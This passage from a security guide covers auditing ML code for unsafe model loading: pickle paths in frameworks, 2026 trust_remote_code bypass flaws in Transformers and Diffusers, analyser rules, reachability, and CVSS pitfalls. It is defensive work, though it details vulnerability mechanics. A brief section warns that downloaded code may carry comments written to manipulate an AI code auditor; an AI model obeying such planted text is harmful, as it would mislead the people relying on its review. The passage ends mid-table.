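**Library internals** are the largest gap. Liu and colleagues started with the documented loading functions of the main machine-learning frameworks and used CodeQL, a code analysis tool, to trace which of them eventually reach `pickle.load`. Whenever they found a function that passes data to pickle, such as `torch.load`, they added it to the targets and searched again, much as an auditor does with wrappers. They then read the code by hand and confirmed each path with a test file.

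They found 22 pickle-based loading paths, in seven categories, across NumPy, Joblib, PyTorch, TensorFlow/Keras and NeMo. Here a path means a particular nesting of archives and compression around a pickle, such as a pickle inside a ZIP file. Twelve of the 22 differ only in which of six compression methods Joblib uses, either directly or inside a NeMo archive. An auditor therefore doesn't need to look for 22 different calls. A short list of entry functions covers them, of which these are the least obvious:

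- `load_model` in Keras, which can open a `.keras` archive whose weights are in NumPy's format and pass them to `numpy.load`
- `restore_from` in NeMo, which unpacks a `.nemo` archive and calls `torch.load` or `joblib.load`
- TorchServe, a server for PyTorch models, which unpacks `.mar` and `.tar.gz` files and calls `torch.load` on the contents

The count dates from August 2025 and the frameworks have changed since, so a team can't use it to check whether its installed versions still contain a given path. It also covers only pickle, not Lambda layers, TorchScript or remote model code.

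Libraries that aren't frameworks have the same problem. DeepSpeed, a library for training large models, began to state the arguments of its own `torch.load` calls in full with *Add explicit parameters for torch.load*. An explicit argument stays the same when PyTorch changes its default, so the auditor has to check which value the library sets. onnxruntime's *Use weights_only for torch.load checkpoints* moved two helper scripts in that widely used inference engine to weights-only mode, well after PyTorch had made it the default. Running the text search over the installed packages in the deployed container image will find calls like these, though it produces a great many results.

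Python can also report pickle use as it happens. Since version 3.8 it has raised an audit event, a notification that a program can listen for, whenever the standard unpickler looks up a global. A few lines at the start of a test run print the chain of calls that led there:

```python
import sys, traceback

def report(event, args):
    if event == "pickle.find_class":
        print("pickle looked up", args, file=sys.stderr)
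        traceback.print_stack()

sys.addaudithook(report)
```

The hook finds calls made through aliases, wrappers and library internals because it doesn't depend on the function's name. It reports only code that the tests run, and only in the process where it is installed. The tests should load files the team already trusts, since the hook as written reports a lookup but doesn't prevent it.

### Code that ran without the user's agreement

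A group of flaws made public between May and July 2026 caused Transformers or Diffusers to run code from a model repository even though the user had left `trust_remote_code` off. Even a complete list of calls with `trust_remote_code=True` would have missed these flaws.

| CVE number | Library | GitHub advisory | Published in 2026 | Affected versions in the official record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44513 | Diffusers | GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v | 7 May (advisory) | Before 0.38.0 |
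| CVE-2026-44827 | Diffusers | GHSA-j7w6-vpvq-j3gm | 14 May | Before 0.38.0 |
| CVE-2026-4372 | Transformers | GHSA-29pf-2h5f-8g72 | 24 May | Before 5.3.0 |
| CVE-2026-5241 | Transformers | GHSA-fgcw-684q-jj6r | 3 June | 5.2.0 |
| CVE-2026-45804 | Diffusers | GHSA-7wx4-6vff-v64p | 15 July | Before 0.38.0 |

Both Transformers flaws began with `config.json`, which most people would regard as plain data. CVE's *Arbitrary Remote Code Execution via `_attn_implementation_internal` Config Injection in huggingface/transformers* (2026) describes the first. Transformers copied every field of the file into its configuration object, including an internal one that selects the code for the model's attention calculation. If that field held the name of a Hugging Face repository, the library downloaded and ran Python code from it without checking `trust_remote_code`, because the developers had built this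 download as a separate feature for fast GPU code.

Pluto Security, which found the flaw, describes a narrower problem than the official record does. Its *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* limits the flaw to versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x with the optional `kernels` package installed. The company counted about 232 million downloads of those versions before the fix, but only about 1.7 million of `kernels` in the same period. Neither figure counts victims, but the second is a better guide to how many installations were exposed. A team on an affected version should upgrade, check whether `kernels` is installed, and search its stored `config.json` files for `_attn_implementation_internal`.

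CVE's *Policy Bypass in LightGlue Nested Config Resolution in huggingface/transformers* (2026) concerns LightGlue, a model that matches points between two images. Loading it also loads a second model's configuration. Version 5.2.0 of transformers took the value of `trust_remote_code` for that second load from the downloaded file instead of from the user, so a repository could allow its own code to run. GitLab's entry links the CVE to its GitHub advisory and to the code change that fixed it.

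GitHub Advisory Database's *Diffusers has a `trust_remote_code` bypass via `custom_pipeline` and local custom components* (2026) explains that Diffusers performed the check in its download function rather than where it loaded code. Loading a model from a local folder skipped the download and therefore the check, so Python files in the folder ran unchecked. This matters for organisations that mirror models internally, since they may have assumed that local copies were safer. In another variant, the library checked the model's repository for custom code and then ran a pipeline from a different repository.

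CVE-2026-44827 came from a small mistake in how the library built a filename. According to CVE's *Diffusers* (2026), if a user gave no custom pipeline, that value was `None`, Python's marker for "nothing". The check treated `None` as no custom code, but the loading step turned it into the filename `None.py` and ran that file if the repository contained one.

The last flaw was that Diffusers fetched and checked the configuration, then fetched the rest of the repository in a second request. CVE's *Diffusers* (2026), the record for CVE-2026-45804, notes that the contents could change in between. PyPA's *Diffusers* (2026), an advisory from the Python packaging community's database, puts the gap at about half a second. Attacking one chosen user was therefore impractical, but an attacker using a popular repository might reach some of its many downloaders. Pinning `revision` to an exact commit prevented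 the attack, because both requests then used the same version of the repository.

Version 0.38.0 fixed all the Diffusers flaws by moving the check to the function that every custom module has to pass through. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) dates that release to 30 April. The first CVE records for these flaws appeared on 14 May, so a team that upgraded only in response to CVEs would have run a vulnerable version for two weeks after the fix was available. The official record for the timing flaw appeared on 15 July, although *FaceHugger* gives the date as 20 May.

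Zaban and Shani also reported a related flaw in Transformers, for which they give no CVE number. After a user had agreed to run remote code, some loading functions fetched the newest version of the Python file, even if it had changed since the configuration was read. The library prints a warning but runs the file anyway. A call with `trust_remote_code=True` and no pinned revision can therefore run code that nobody on the team has seen.

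### What to record for each call

These cases show why a filename and line number aren't enough. Two identical calls may behave differently because of a library version or a variable in a container file. For the invented project above, two of the entries might look like this:

| Location | Call | Installed version | Setting that actually applies | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `src/train.py:88` | `torch.load`, no `weights_only` | PyTorch 2.9 | Unrestricted, because of line 14 of `train.Dockerfile` | Path from the `--resume` option; files in a shared bucket |
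| `scripts/serve.sh:9` | Model server with `--trust-remote-code` | Transformers 5.2.0 | Remote code allowed | Public repository, revision not pinned |

The team should take the installed version from the deployed image, because a requirements file may allow a range of versions. The inventory should also include calls to `from_pretrained` that leave remote code off, with the library version each one uses. If another flaw of this kind appears, the team can then look up which services it affects without searching the code again.

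## Searching code with Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL

A text search gives the auditor a long list of lines to read, and someone has to repeat it whenever the code changes. Static analysers, which search source code for dangerous patterns without running it, return fewer irrelevant lines and can run automatically on every change. Three are common in Python projects. Bandit reports calls to functions on a fixed list. Semgrep reports code that matches a pattern, and a team can write its own patterns. CodeQL follows data through a program and reports a dangerous call only if untrusted data can reach it.

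All three work mainly from Python source, so the auditor still needs the inventory. In the invented project from the text search, five lines needed attention, and Bandit would report only `torch.load(args.resume)` in `train.py`. It doesn't scan the Dockerfile, the shell script or the notebook, and it has no check for `joblib.load`. Notebooks are easy to add, because `jupyter nbconvert --to script` turns one into a Python file without running its cells.

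### How Bandit matches calls

Bandit parses each Python file into a syntax tree, in which every function call is a separate node. It therefore ignores comments that merely mention pickle, and it recognises `pkl.load` after `import pickle as pkl`. Three of its checks concern model loading:

| Check | Reports | Doesn't report |
|---|---|---|
| B301 | Loading calls in `pickle`, `dill`, `shelve` and `jsonpickle`, and `pandas.read_pickle` | `joblib.load`, `cloudpickle.load`, `numpy.load` |
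| B614 | `torch.load` without `weights_only=True` | Calls to a function that wraps `torch.load` |
| B615 | Hugging Face downloads that don't name an exact commit | `trust_remote_code=True` on a download that does |

Bandit's *blacklist_calls* lists every call that B301 flags. Some teams run Ruff, a general Python code checker, instead of Bandit. Astral's *suspicious-pickle-usage (S301)* describes Ruff's equivalent of B301, but those teams need to check separately whether their version of Ruff also flags `torch.load`.

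B614 checks only the name of the call and the value of `weights_only`. *Merge branch 'main' into sphinx_pyscript*, by Bandit developer ericwb (2025), includes a test file with five `torch.load` calls, and Bandit should flag the three that lack `weights_only=True`. The same update fixed the older check, which skipped any call with `map_location="cpu"`, an argument programmers routinely add when loading a model on a machine without a GPU. A clean B614 result from before February 2025 may therefore be wrong. Bandit's *B614* describes the corrected check as of version 1.8.3, and Bandit has since extended the check to `torch.serialization.load`.

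B614 also raises some false alarms. Chris-tpt reported two to the developers in *B614 False Positive when using torch.jit.load*. Bandit flags `torch.jit.load`, which has no `weights_only` setting, because the name contains `torch` and ends in `load`. It also flags a plain `torch.load(path)`, even on versions of PyTorch where weights-only mode is the default.

An auditor shouldn't dismiss either kind automatically. TorchScript files from outside belong on the inventory anyway. In the invented project, the plain call in `train.py` is unrestricted because of the environment variable in the Dockerfile. Writing `weights_only=True` into the call removes the warning and stops that variable from affecting the call.

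Libraries can contain the same pattern. The `Trainer` class in Transformers, for example, restores the state of its random number generators with a `torch.load` call that lacks `weights_only=True`, according to an April 2026 advisory in GCVE, a public vulnerability database. Bandit would flag that call only if the auditor scanned the installed Transformers package as well as the project.

Bandit's *B615* check counts a branch such as `main` or a tag such as `v1.0.0` as unsafe, because either can later point to different files. Even naming an exact commit doesn't guarantee that a library will use it for everything it downloads. According to Corgea's *vLLM's Artifact Pin Decay allows pinned deployments to load unpinned code*, deployments of the vLLM inference server that named a revision could still load Python code, image processors and some weights from the repository's default version. This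 flaw (CVE-2026-47155) is in vLLM, so searching the team's own code can't reveal it.

### Writing a Semgrep rule

A Semgrep rule is a short YAML file with one or more code patterns. In a pattern, `...` stands for any number of arguments, and a name beginning with `$` stands for any piece of code.

Trail of Bits' *Secure your machine learning with Semgrep* introduced 11 rules for machine-learning code in 2022. One covers four PyTorch functions that exchange pickled objects between processes. The text search above misses two of them, `all_gather_object` and `gather_object`, because their names don't contain `_object_list`. Another rule flags `numpy.load` with `allow_pickle` set to `True` or any positive number, since Python treats `allow_pickle=1` as true.

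By November 2024, Trail of Bits had 24 Semgrep rules for Python, including ones for joblib, Keras and TensorFlow. Some of the rules concern speed or random numbers, not unsafe loading. The command `semgrep --config "p/trailofbits"` runs them all. Semgrep skips files that match the project's `.gitignore` unless the auditor adds `--no-git-ignore`.

A team will usually want a few rules of its own as well. This one finds `torch.load` calls that turn weights-only mode off or name their own pickle module:

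```yaml
rules:
  - id: torch-load-unrestricted
    pattern-either:
      - pattern: torch.load(..., weights_only=False, ...)
      - pattern: torch.load(..., pickle_module=$MODULE, ...)
    message: This call can run code from the file it loads.
    languages: [python]
    severity: ERROR
```

Suppose a project contains these four lines:

```python
a = torch.load("a.pt", weights_only=True)
b = torch.load("b.pt", map_location="cpu", weights_only=False)
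c = torch.load("c.pt", pickle_module=dill)
d = load_checkpoint("d.pt", weights_only=False)
```

Line `a` matches neither pattern, so Semgrep correctly doesn't flag it. Line `b` matches the `weights_only=False` pattern, where `...` stands for the filename and `map_location`. Line `c` matches the `pickle_module` pattern. Line `d` is as dangerous as `b`, but the rule misses it because the function has a different name.

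`load_checkpoint` is the team's own wrapper, defined in another file, and its last line is `return torch.load(path, **options)`. The rule misses that line too, because `weights_only` is passed inside `options` and doesn't appear in the line's text.

Replacing the two patterns with these catches both:

```yaml
    pattern-either:
      - pattern: $LOAD(..., weights_only=False, ...)
      - patterns:
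          - pattern: torch.load(...)
          - pattern-not: torch.load(..., weights_only=True, ...)
```

`$LOAD` matches a function of any name, so Semgrep now reports `d` along with `b`. The remaining patterns report every `torch.load` call that doesn't contain `weights_only=True`, including the line inside the wrapper, plain calls such as the one in `train.py`, and line `c`. Line `a` still passes. The patterns don't need a special case for `pickle_module`, because PyTorch raises an error if a call combines it with `weights_only=True`.

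A scan of the project doesn't include the source of installed libraries, so the rule must include the name of each library function that wraps an unsafe loader. Checkmarx, a security company, found that `load_learner` in the deep-learning library fastai calls `torch.load` without any safety setting, and that the language-processing library Flair does much the same. It also notes that `from_pretrained_fastai` in Hugging Face's download library can fetch and load a fastai model in one step. A project that uses fastai should add `load_learner(...)` and `from_pretrained_fastai(...)` to the rule.

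Semgrep's *Insecure Deserialization in Python* also describes data-flow rules, which report a call such as `pickle.loads` when data from an HTTP request reaches it. Semgrep's *Python support* lists torch, joblib, NumPy, pandas and dill among the deserialisation libraries it covers. The data-flow rules suit a web service that accepts uploaded models. A nightly job that loads checkpoints from a storage bucket receives no HTTP requests, so it needs the plain pattern.

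### What CodeQL counts as untrusted

CodeQL converts source code into a database and runs queries on it. Its `py/unsafe-deserialization` query looks for a path from a source, where untrusted data enters the program, to a sink, a call that could do harm with that data. GitHub's *Class Decoding* documents the `mayExecuteInput` property, which marks calls that can run code from their input. CodeQL reports every step of each path it finds, even across several files. A text search can't do this, and having the full path saves the auditor a lot of reading.

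By default, CodeQL's sources in Python code are remote ones, such as incoming HTTP requests, so a model file on disk isn't a source. The example in GitHub's *Deserialization of user-controlled data* is a web application that passes part of a request to `pickle.loads`. In *Question*, krasnopg asked the developers how to make the query report a function that opens a local file and passes it to `yaml.load`.

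GitHub's 2024 change *Python* divides sources into kinds, called threat models, that a team can switch on. The kind `file` covers data from `open()`, `commandargs` covers values from the command line, and `response` covers replies from other servers. The developers left `response` off for Python so that existing results wouldn't change.

Enabling CodeQL's `file` threat model is of limited help with model loading. If a program opens a file and passes it to `pickle.load`, CodeQL can follow the data from `open()`. But `torch.load(path)` receives only a path, and PyTorch opens the file itself, so the project's code contains no `open()` call for CodeQL to start from. Downloads from Hugging Face have the same problem, because `hf_hub_download` saves the file and returns its path.

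The query also has to treat `torch.load` as a sink, and it probably doesn't. Its help page names only pickle, marshal (another built-in Python format) and YAML. In August 2026 GitHub's *Supported languages and frameworks* listed dill and PyYAML, but not torch, joblib or huggingface_hub. The list is incomplete, however, since GitHub's *Module Joblib* and GitHub's *Module Pandas* document support for two libraries that don't appear on it. A small test file settles the question for whichever version a team has installed:

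```python
import io, pickle, torch
from flask import request

def control():
    return pickle.load(io.BytesIO(request.data))

def torch_case():
    return torch.load(io.BytesIO(request.data), weights_only=False)

def file_case(path):
    with open(path, "rb") as f:
        return pickle.load(f)
```

The auditor only needs to analyse this file, not run it. CodeQL should report `control`. If it reports `control` but not `torch_case`, it doesn't treat `torch.load` as dangerous, because the two functions are otherwise alike. It should report `file_case` only after the auditor adds `--threat-model=file` to the `codeql database analyze` command. If it still doesn't, the query doesn't support threat models. This is worth checking because, according to the developers' note, only "most" data-flow queries support them.

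A team can add missing sources and sinks to CodeQL with a data extension, a YAML file whose format GitHub describes as beta. If the extension lists `hf_hub_download` as a source and `torch.load` as a sink, CodeQL can trace a downloaded file from one to the other. Without these additions, a scan with no findings is very little evidence that the team's model loading is safe.

### Three analysers on 45,000 repositories

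Siddiq and colleagues ran all three tools on the custom Python code in model repositories, so their results show what an auditor can expect from real machine-learning code. They looked for repositories with a `custom_code` tag or files that the libraries import automatically, such as `hubconf.py`. They also included everything on OpenMMLab, a collection of computer-vision models with its own loading library. The last three columns give the share of custom-code repositories in which each tool reported at least one problem.

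| Platform | Repositories | With custom code | Bandit | Semgrep | CodeQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 (1.74%) | 7.70% | 4.60% | 5.16% |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 (3.20%) | 31.92% | 4.54% | 0.50% |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 (4.65%) | 6.73% | 15.94% | 5.04% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 (100%) | 75.00% | 12.50% | None |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 (100%) | 46.15% | 38.46% | None |

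Only a small share of models on Hugging Face include custom code, but the number has grown sharply. Users created a few dozen repositories with custom code per month in late 2022, and 4,898 in April 2025.

Model repositories also contain training scripts and old utilities that never run when a model is loaded. To exclude these, Siddiq and colleagues used reachability analysis, which works out what code a program can execute from a given starting point. Their tool, JARVIS, builds a call graph, a map of which functions call which others. It starts from the files the library imports and follows function calls until it finds no new functions.

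If `hubconf.py` calls `build()`, which calls `read_stats()`, which contains a `pickle.load`, the analysis keeps that call. It drops a `pickle.load` in `train.py` in the same repository if no chain of calls from `hubconf.py` reaches it. This filtering cut 128,487 Python files to 67,009.

An auditor can do the same with a team's own service, starting from its launch script, to decide which findings to read first. But deleting the other findings would be a mistake.

 

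A call graph may miss calls to functions that a Python program chooses by name at run time, as Hydra does with `_target_`. Siddiq and colleagues therefore treat their results as lower bounds. Reachability here means only that the program can execute a call, not that an attacker can supply the file.

Most of Bandit's findings had nothing to do with loading. It produced about 95,000 findings on Hugging Face, and 74,298 of them were `assert` statements, which programmers use to check their assumptions. Bandit flags these because Python skips them in optimised mode. Reading the `assert` findings at one minute each would take one person about 31 working weeks. Another 10,097 findings were possible hard-coded passwords, and 3,803 came from B615.

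The 7.70% in the table is a poor guide to how many repositories are dangerous, because a single `assert` counts as a finding. Running Bandit with `-t B301,B614,B615` limits it to the checks that concern model loading.

Semgrep's results were more relevant, but less so than Siddiq and colleagues suggest when they describe a strong concentration of security-critical issues. The most frequent rule on Hugging Face, with 1,946 findings (42% of the total), flags NumPy functions inside PyTorch code. According to Trail of Bits, these functions can break a model's export to another format or repeat random numbers, but neither problem lets a file run code. Pickle use in PyTorch came next with 1,557 findings, followed by 494 uses of `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code.

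On the same repositories, 98% of CodeQL's findings were possible timing attacks, in which the time a program takes to compare a secret reveals part of it. Unsafe deserialisation wasn't among the three weaknesses CodeQL reported most often, although Semgrep reported it 1,737 times. CodeQL's default sources probably explain this, since few model repositories contain a web server. Siddiq and colleagues also used CodeQL 2.15.0, which predates the threat models.

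They also read 612 developer posts about `trust_remote_code` and `trust_repo`, which help explain why unsafe flags stay in code. Many developers were trying to get a model to load, often through a pipeline or hosting service that didn't pass the setting on. Some believed the flag only allowed metadata to load, and others confused it with pinning a revision.

When an auditor finds `trust_remote_code=True`, a developer may have added it to get past an old error without deciding to trust the repository. The quickest check is to remove the flag and see whether the model still loads, because Transformers may now have built-in support for that architecture.

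### Language models as code auditors

A language model can read code that fits no fixed pattern, such as a home-made import function, or a setting that passes through three files before it reaches `torch.load`. It can also triage findings, separating those worth investigating from the rest. Companies already sell such tools, including Corgea, which advertises an analyser that ranks flaws by how exploitable they are and proposes fixes.

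A team can run a small trial to estimate how often a model will be wrong about its code, which can't be judged from the model's general reputation. Someone plants ten unsafe loads in a copy of the codebase, some behind wrappers, aliases and configuration files, and adds ten safe calls that look similar. If the model reports nine of the unsafe loads and two of the safe calls, it has missed a tenth of the planted problems, and 2 of its 11 reports are false alarms. The model's answers can vary between runs, so the trial needs several.

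The model should give the file, the line and the chain of calls for each finding so a person can check it quickly. It shouldn't close findings on its own, because a false alarm takes a few minutes to check, but nobody may look again at a real flaw that the model has dismissed. Downloaded code can also contain comments written to manipulate a model's output, so the model should work on a read-only copy, without credentials or internet access.

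### Failing the build on new findings

For the build check itself, a fixed rule is the better choice because it gives the same answer every time. These two commands can run on every proposed change:

```sh
semgrep scan --config rules/torch-load.yml --error --baseline-commit "$BASE"
bandit -r src -t B301,B614,B615 -b bandit-baseline.json
```

`$BASE` is the commit that the change started from. Semgrep leaves out findings that already existed there, and `--error` makes the build fail if any others remain. Bandit fails the build by default when it reports any findings. It compares its findings with a saved baseline, which the team creates once by running Bandit with `-f json -o bandit-baseline.json` instead of `-b`.

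Bandit's baseline matches findings by file and check, not by line, so if `train.py` already has one accepted `torch.load` finding, a programmer can add a second and the build will still pass. The baseline is useful while the team works through its old calls, but the team should delete it afterwards. From then on, every finding without a recorded exception should fail the build.

CodeQL takes longer to run. GitHub can run it on each pull request and block merging while a serious alert is open, but a nightly run is enough for many teams.

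Some unsafe calls will have to stay for a while, and the simplest place to record an exception is next to the call:

```python
# EXC-014: whole-model checkpoint from 2022. Owner: speech team. Expires 2027-03-01.
model = torch.load(OLD, weights_only=False)  # nosec B614  # nosemgrep: torch-load-unrestricted
```

The `nosec` comment silences Bandit's B614 check on that line, and `nosemgrep` silences the named Semgrep rule. A bare `# nosec` silences every Bandit check on the line, including ones the programmer never considered. Neither Bandit nor Semgrep reads the expiry date, so the team needs a small scheduled job that searches for `EXC-` and raises an alarm when a date has passed. Auditors should run Bandit once with `--ignore-nosec` and Semgrep once with `--disable-nosem` to see the findings that these comments suppress.

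A helper function in ONNX Runtime loads test checkpoints with `weights_only=True`, but falls back to plain `torch.load` on PyTorch versions too old to have the setting. The extended rule would correctly flag the fallback line, because the load is unrestricted on those versions. The project could reasonably make an exception for that line for as long as it supports those versions.

A programmer who can edit the rule file, the baseline or the build definition can turn off the check in the same change that adds an unsafe call. Changes to those files should therefore need a second person's approval. The team should also test the check by adding an unsafe `torch.load` on a trial branch, in a file that already contains an accepted one, and confirming that the build fails.

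## Deciding which findings an attacker can reach

The inventory and the analysers produce a list of calls that could run code from a file. Few teams can fix them all at once, and some can safely wait. A finding helps an attacker only if someone who can supply the file lacks the rights of the process that loads it. For example, if only a program's own account can write to its pickle cache, anyone who can change the cache already has that account's rights. But if customers can upload checkpoints that a server unpickles, any customer can gain the server's access to other customers' data.

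### Five questions for each finding

| Question | Where to look | Answers that raise the priority |
|---|---|---|
| Who can write the bytes? | Permissions on buckets, folders and repositories; upload features | Strangers, customers, or a job that handles outside files |
| By what route do they arrive? | Listening ports, web endpoints, download code, command-line options | A network message or web request that needs no login |
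| Does any check run before the load? | The code between receiving the bytes and loading them | No check, or a check on the loaded object |
| Which process loads them, and with what rights? | The process's account, files, tokens and cloud role | Root, production credentials, or write access to stored models |
| Does a later step undo a safe setting? | Exception handlers, wrappers and environment variables | A second, unrestricted attempt |

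If nobody can answer a question, the auditor should assume the worst answer until the stage's owner shows otherwise.

ZenML, a framework for building machine-learning pipelines, can save a step's output as a pickle in a shared store. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-68772* (2026) describes how, in version 0.94.6, anyone with write access to that store could replace an output with a malicious pickle. Its code would run when any user or pipeline next loaded the output.

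An attacker can also reach one job through another that writes its input files. Suppose a conversion job downloads public checkpoints and writes the results to a bucket, and a training job loads from that bucket. Only staff accounts and the conversion job can write there. But if the conversion job unpickles its downloads, a stranger who publishes a model can take over that job and use its access to write to the bucket. The auditor should start with the stages that handle outside files, then trace where they can write and which jobs load from those places.

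**The route.** Source code may not show which network address a service listens on, because a launch script often sets it. Running `ss -ltn` inside the deployed container lists the listening sockets. Here are two lines of invented output, shortened:

```
LISTEN  127.0.0.1:8080
LISTEN  0.0.0.0:5555
```

Port 8080 accepts connections only from the same machine or, in Kubernetes, the same pod. Port 5555 accepts them on every network interface, which is usually also what an address of `*` or `[::]` means.

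Besides checking listening ports, the auditor needs to know which machines a service receives objects from and who can choose those machines. For example, LMDeploy, a language-model server, receives pickled messages from other servers when several share the work. According to VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization*, a caller could control which server supplied those messages.

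LMDeploy checked each message's type only after `recv_pyobj` had unpickled it. A useful check happens before loading and compares the bytes with something their sender can't change, such as a digest in a reviewed source file. A digest stored beside the model isn't enough, because anyone who can replace the model can probably replace the digest too. The program must also load the same bytes it checked. If it computes the digest of a file on a shared disk and then reopens the file by path, someone could swap the file in between.

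The auditor should record what the model-loading process can read, write and connect to, and above all whether it can write to stored models.

### Three cases with different exposure

Three flaws disclosed in 2026 involve loading pickled data without restriction, but an attacker needs something different for each.

LMCache is open-source software that speeds up language-model servers such as vLLM. In its multiprocess mode, the cache runs as a separate server and exchanges messages with worker processes through ZeroMQ, the messaging library behind PyZMQ. The server required no login and unpickled part of a message while reading its arguments, before checking the message's type, so an attacker who could connect to it could run code with one message. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported these details from JFrog, the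 security company that found the flaw (CVE-2026-105192).

By default, the server listened only on its own machine. LMCache's example Kubernetes deployment changed this setting so that the server listened on every interface, which exposed any team that copied the example. A firewall reduced the number of machines that could connect, but any machine that could still connect could run code on the server. The official containers also ran the process as root.

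OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), an entry on a threat-tracking site, lists versions from 0.3.9 onward, but before 0.5.6, as affected. Version 0.5.6 replaced pickle with a message format that accepts only listed types. It also made the example deployments listen only on the local machine and stopped running the containers as root. The last two changes would have limited the harm even if the unsafe load had remained.

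GPT-SoVITS is a voice-cloning program with a web endpoint, `/set_model`, for changing the model. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-140281* (2026) reports that an attacker can trigger unsafe deserialisation through this endpoint without an account or any action by a user. The entry rates the attack's complexity as high, possibly because the attacker must first get a malicious file onto the server.

In 2025, GitHub Security Lab reported earlier flaws in the same program, which passed the value of a drop-down menu on a web page to `torch.load` as a file path. A menu limits what an ordinary user can pick, but an attacker can send the server a different value directly, and that value will reach `torch.load` unless the server checks it first.

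When a web request can choose a path, the auditor should look for any way an outsider could put a file where the process can read it, such as an upload feature or a shared folder. If there is none, the finding is less urgent, but the server should still accept only names from a fixed list of models.

The third case is a script in ml-engineering, a public handbook on training large models. MITRE's *CVE-2026-31214* (2026) records that `torch-checkpoint-shrink.py` calls `torch.load` without `weights_only=True`. An attacker has to get someone to run the script on a malicious checkpoint, and then gains that person's rights. This is plausible because people do process checkpoints made by others. If the call omits the argument rather than setting it to `False`, the attack will normally fail on PyTorch 2.6 or later.

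### Settings that a later step undoes

A search that judges each line separately can approve a safe call and miss what happens when it fails. This invented function contains such a fallback:

```python
def load_weights(path):
    try:
        return torch.load(path, weights_only=True)
    except Exception:
        return torch.load(path, weights_only=False)
```

Weights-only mode raises an error if a file refers to a function that isn't on its allowlist. The `except` branch then loads the same file without restriction, so the first call gives no protection against a malicious pickle.

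Programmers can end up writing this code by following a PyTorch error message. According to the message in the 2.6.0 source, repeating the load with `weights_only=False` "will likely succeed", but users should do this only if the file came from a trusted source. The function above repeats the load for every file.

Whether an attacker can reach the fallback depends on what triggers it. In the ONNX Runtime test helper, the trigger is the installed version of PyTorch, which an attacker who supplies a file can't choose. In `load_weights`, the attacker can trigger the fallback just by supplying a file that makes the first load fail.

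A fallback inside a library is harder to find, because the project's own code contains only one ordinary call. ez-lbz reported such a fallback in `torch.export.load` in PyTorch 2.10.0, and the author of the loaded file can trigger it. The text search given earlier misses this function, so the auditor should add `export\.load` to the pattern. Teams on other versions should read the function's source before relying on it.

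Wrappers can undo a safe default without any error. This one appears to pass on PyTorch's own defaults:

```python
def load_checkpoint(path, map_location=None, pickle_module=pickle):
    return torch.load(path, map_location, pickle_module)
```

The programmer copied the arguments from the documentation, where the default is `pickle_module=pickle`. In the 2.6.0 source, however, the default is `None`, so passing even the ordinary pickle module turns weights-only mode off. The extended Semgrep rule flags this line, but a reviewer who checks it against the documentation could easily dismiss the warning.

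A short test finds both problems without any malicious file:

```python
class Marker:
    pass

torch.save(Marker(), "marker.pt")
load_checkpoint("marker.pt")   # should raise an error
```

Weights-only mode should reject `Marker`, because it isn't on the allowlist. If the load succeeds, something has turned the restriction off. The test should run in the deployed container, so that it also picks up the environment variables there. The test doesn't cover `torch.export.load`, which expects a different kind of file.

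### Why severity scores mislead

Vulnerability databases rate flaws from 0 to 10 with a system called CVSS. These scores are a poor guide to which findings an attacker can reach in a particular pipeline.

SGLang, another language-model server, had flaws of both kinds. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, described two network features that unpickled messages without authentication. It also described a script that unpickled saved crash data to replay it, and judged that flaw to have "low applicability but high impact". Orca Security, which found the flaws, scored the one in a network feature, the message broker, at 9.8 and the one in the script at 7.8.

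| Flaw | What an attacker needs | CVSS 3.1 score |
|---|---|---|
| LMCache server | A connection to an exposed port | 9.8 |
| SGLang message broker | A connection to its port, with the feature switched on | 9.8 |
| ml-engineering script | A user who runs it on a malicious file | 9.8 |
| PyTorch's weights-only flaw, CVE-2026-24747 | A user who loads a malicious file | 8.8 |
| GPT-SoVITS endpoint | A web request, in an attack rated as complex | 8.1 |
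| SGLang replay script | A user who replays a malicious file | 7.8 |

The ml-engineering script scores the same as two network servers and higher than the GPT-SoVITS endpoint. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, assigned the score and recorded that the attack needs no user interaction and that attackers could automate it. That seems to conflict with the description in MITRE's record, where the code runs with the rights of "the user running the script".

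Changing only the user-interaction value to "required" lowers the script's score from 9.8 to 8.8, the score OSV lists for the PyTorch flaw. Treating the attack as local as well lowers it to 7.8, the score given to the SGLang replay script. Three scorers have each given a different score to flaws that all depend on someone opening a malicious file.

The formula also limits how much exposure can affect the result. For a flaw whose effects stay within one system, CVSS 3.1 adds an impact score to an exploitability score and rounds up the total. A flaw that lets an attacker run arbitrary code normally counts as a complete loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, which contributes about 5.9 points. Exploitability adds between 0.1 and 3.9. Such a flaw therefore scores at least 6.0, even if almost nobody can reach it.

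Published scores usually describe a product in general, not one team's installation. According to The Hacker News, JFrog's 9.8 for LMCache applies to a server that other machines can reach, so it overstates the risk for a team that kept the default setting. Scores also depend on the CVSS version. OffSeq lists two VulnCheck scores for GPT-SoVITS, 9.2 (critical) under CVSS 4.0 and 8.1 (high) under 3.1, so a team that responds only to critical flaws would act only if it used the 4.0 score.

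Labels can mislead in the same way. Vulners' *BIT-PYTORCH-2026-4538 PyTorch pt2 Loading deserialization* classes the flaw in PyTorch's `.pt2` loader as exploitable only from a local environment. The load happens locally, but the file may come from a stranger on the internet. OffSeq files the LMCache flaw under missing authentication, so a team that filters its feed for deserialisation flaws would miss it.

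Ratings from static analysers don't necessarily show whether an attacker can reach a finding. According to its documentation, Bandit rates an unsafe `torch.load` call as medium severity and high confidence. It bases these ratings on the form of the call alone, without checking whether the file comes from a stranger or from the program itself.

### Ranking twelve findings in an invented project

Suppose the invented project from the earlier sections labels product photos for online shops. Customers can upload their own checkpoints, and six engineers can write to the bucket that holds the company's models. The inventory and the analysers have produced twelve findings, ranked here:

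| Rank | Finding | Who can supply the bytes | What the process can reach | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `src/upload.py:57`, `torch.load` with `weights_only=False` | Any customer | Every customer's photos | Now |
| 2 | `src/convert.py:41`, safe load with an unrestricted fallback | Anyone whose public model the team tries | The model bucket, with write access | Now |
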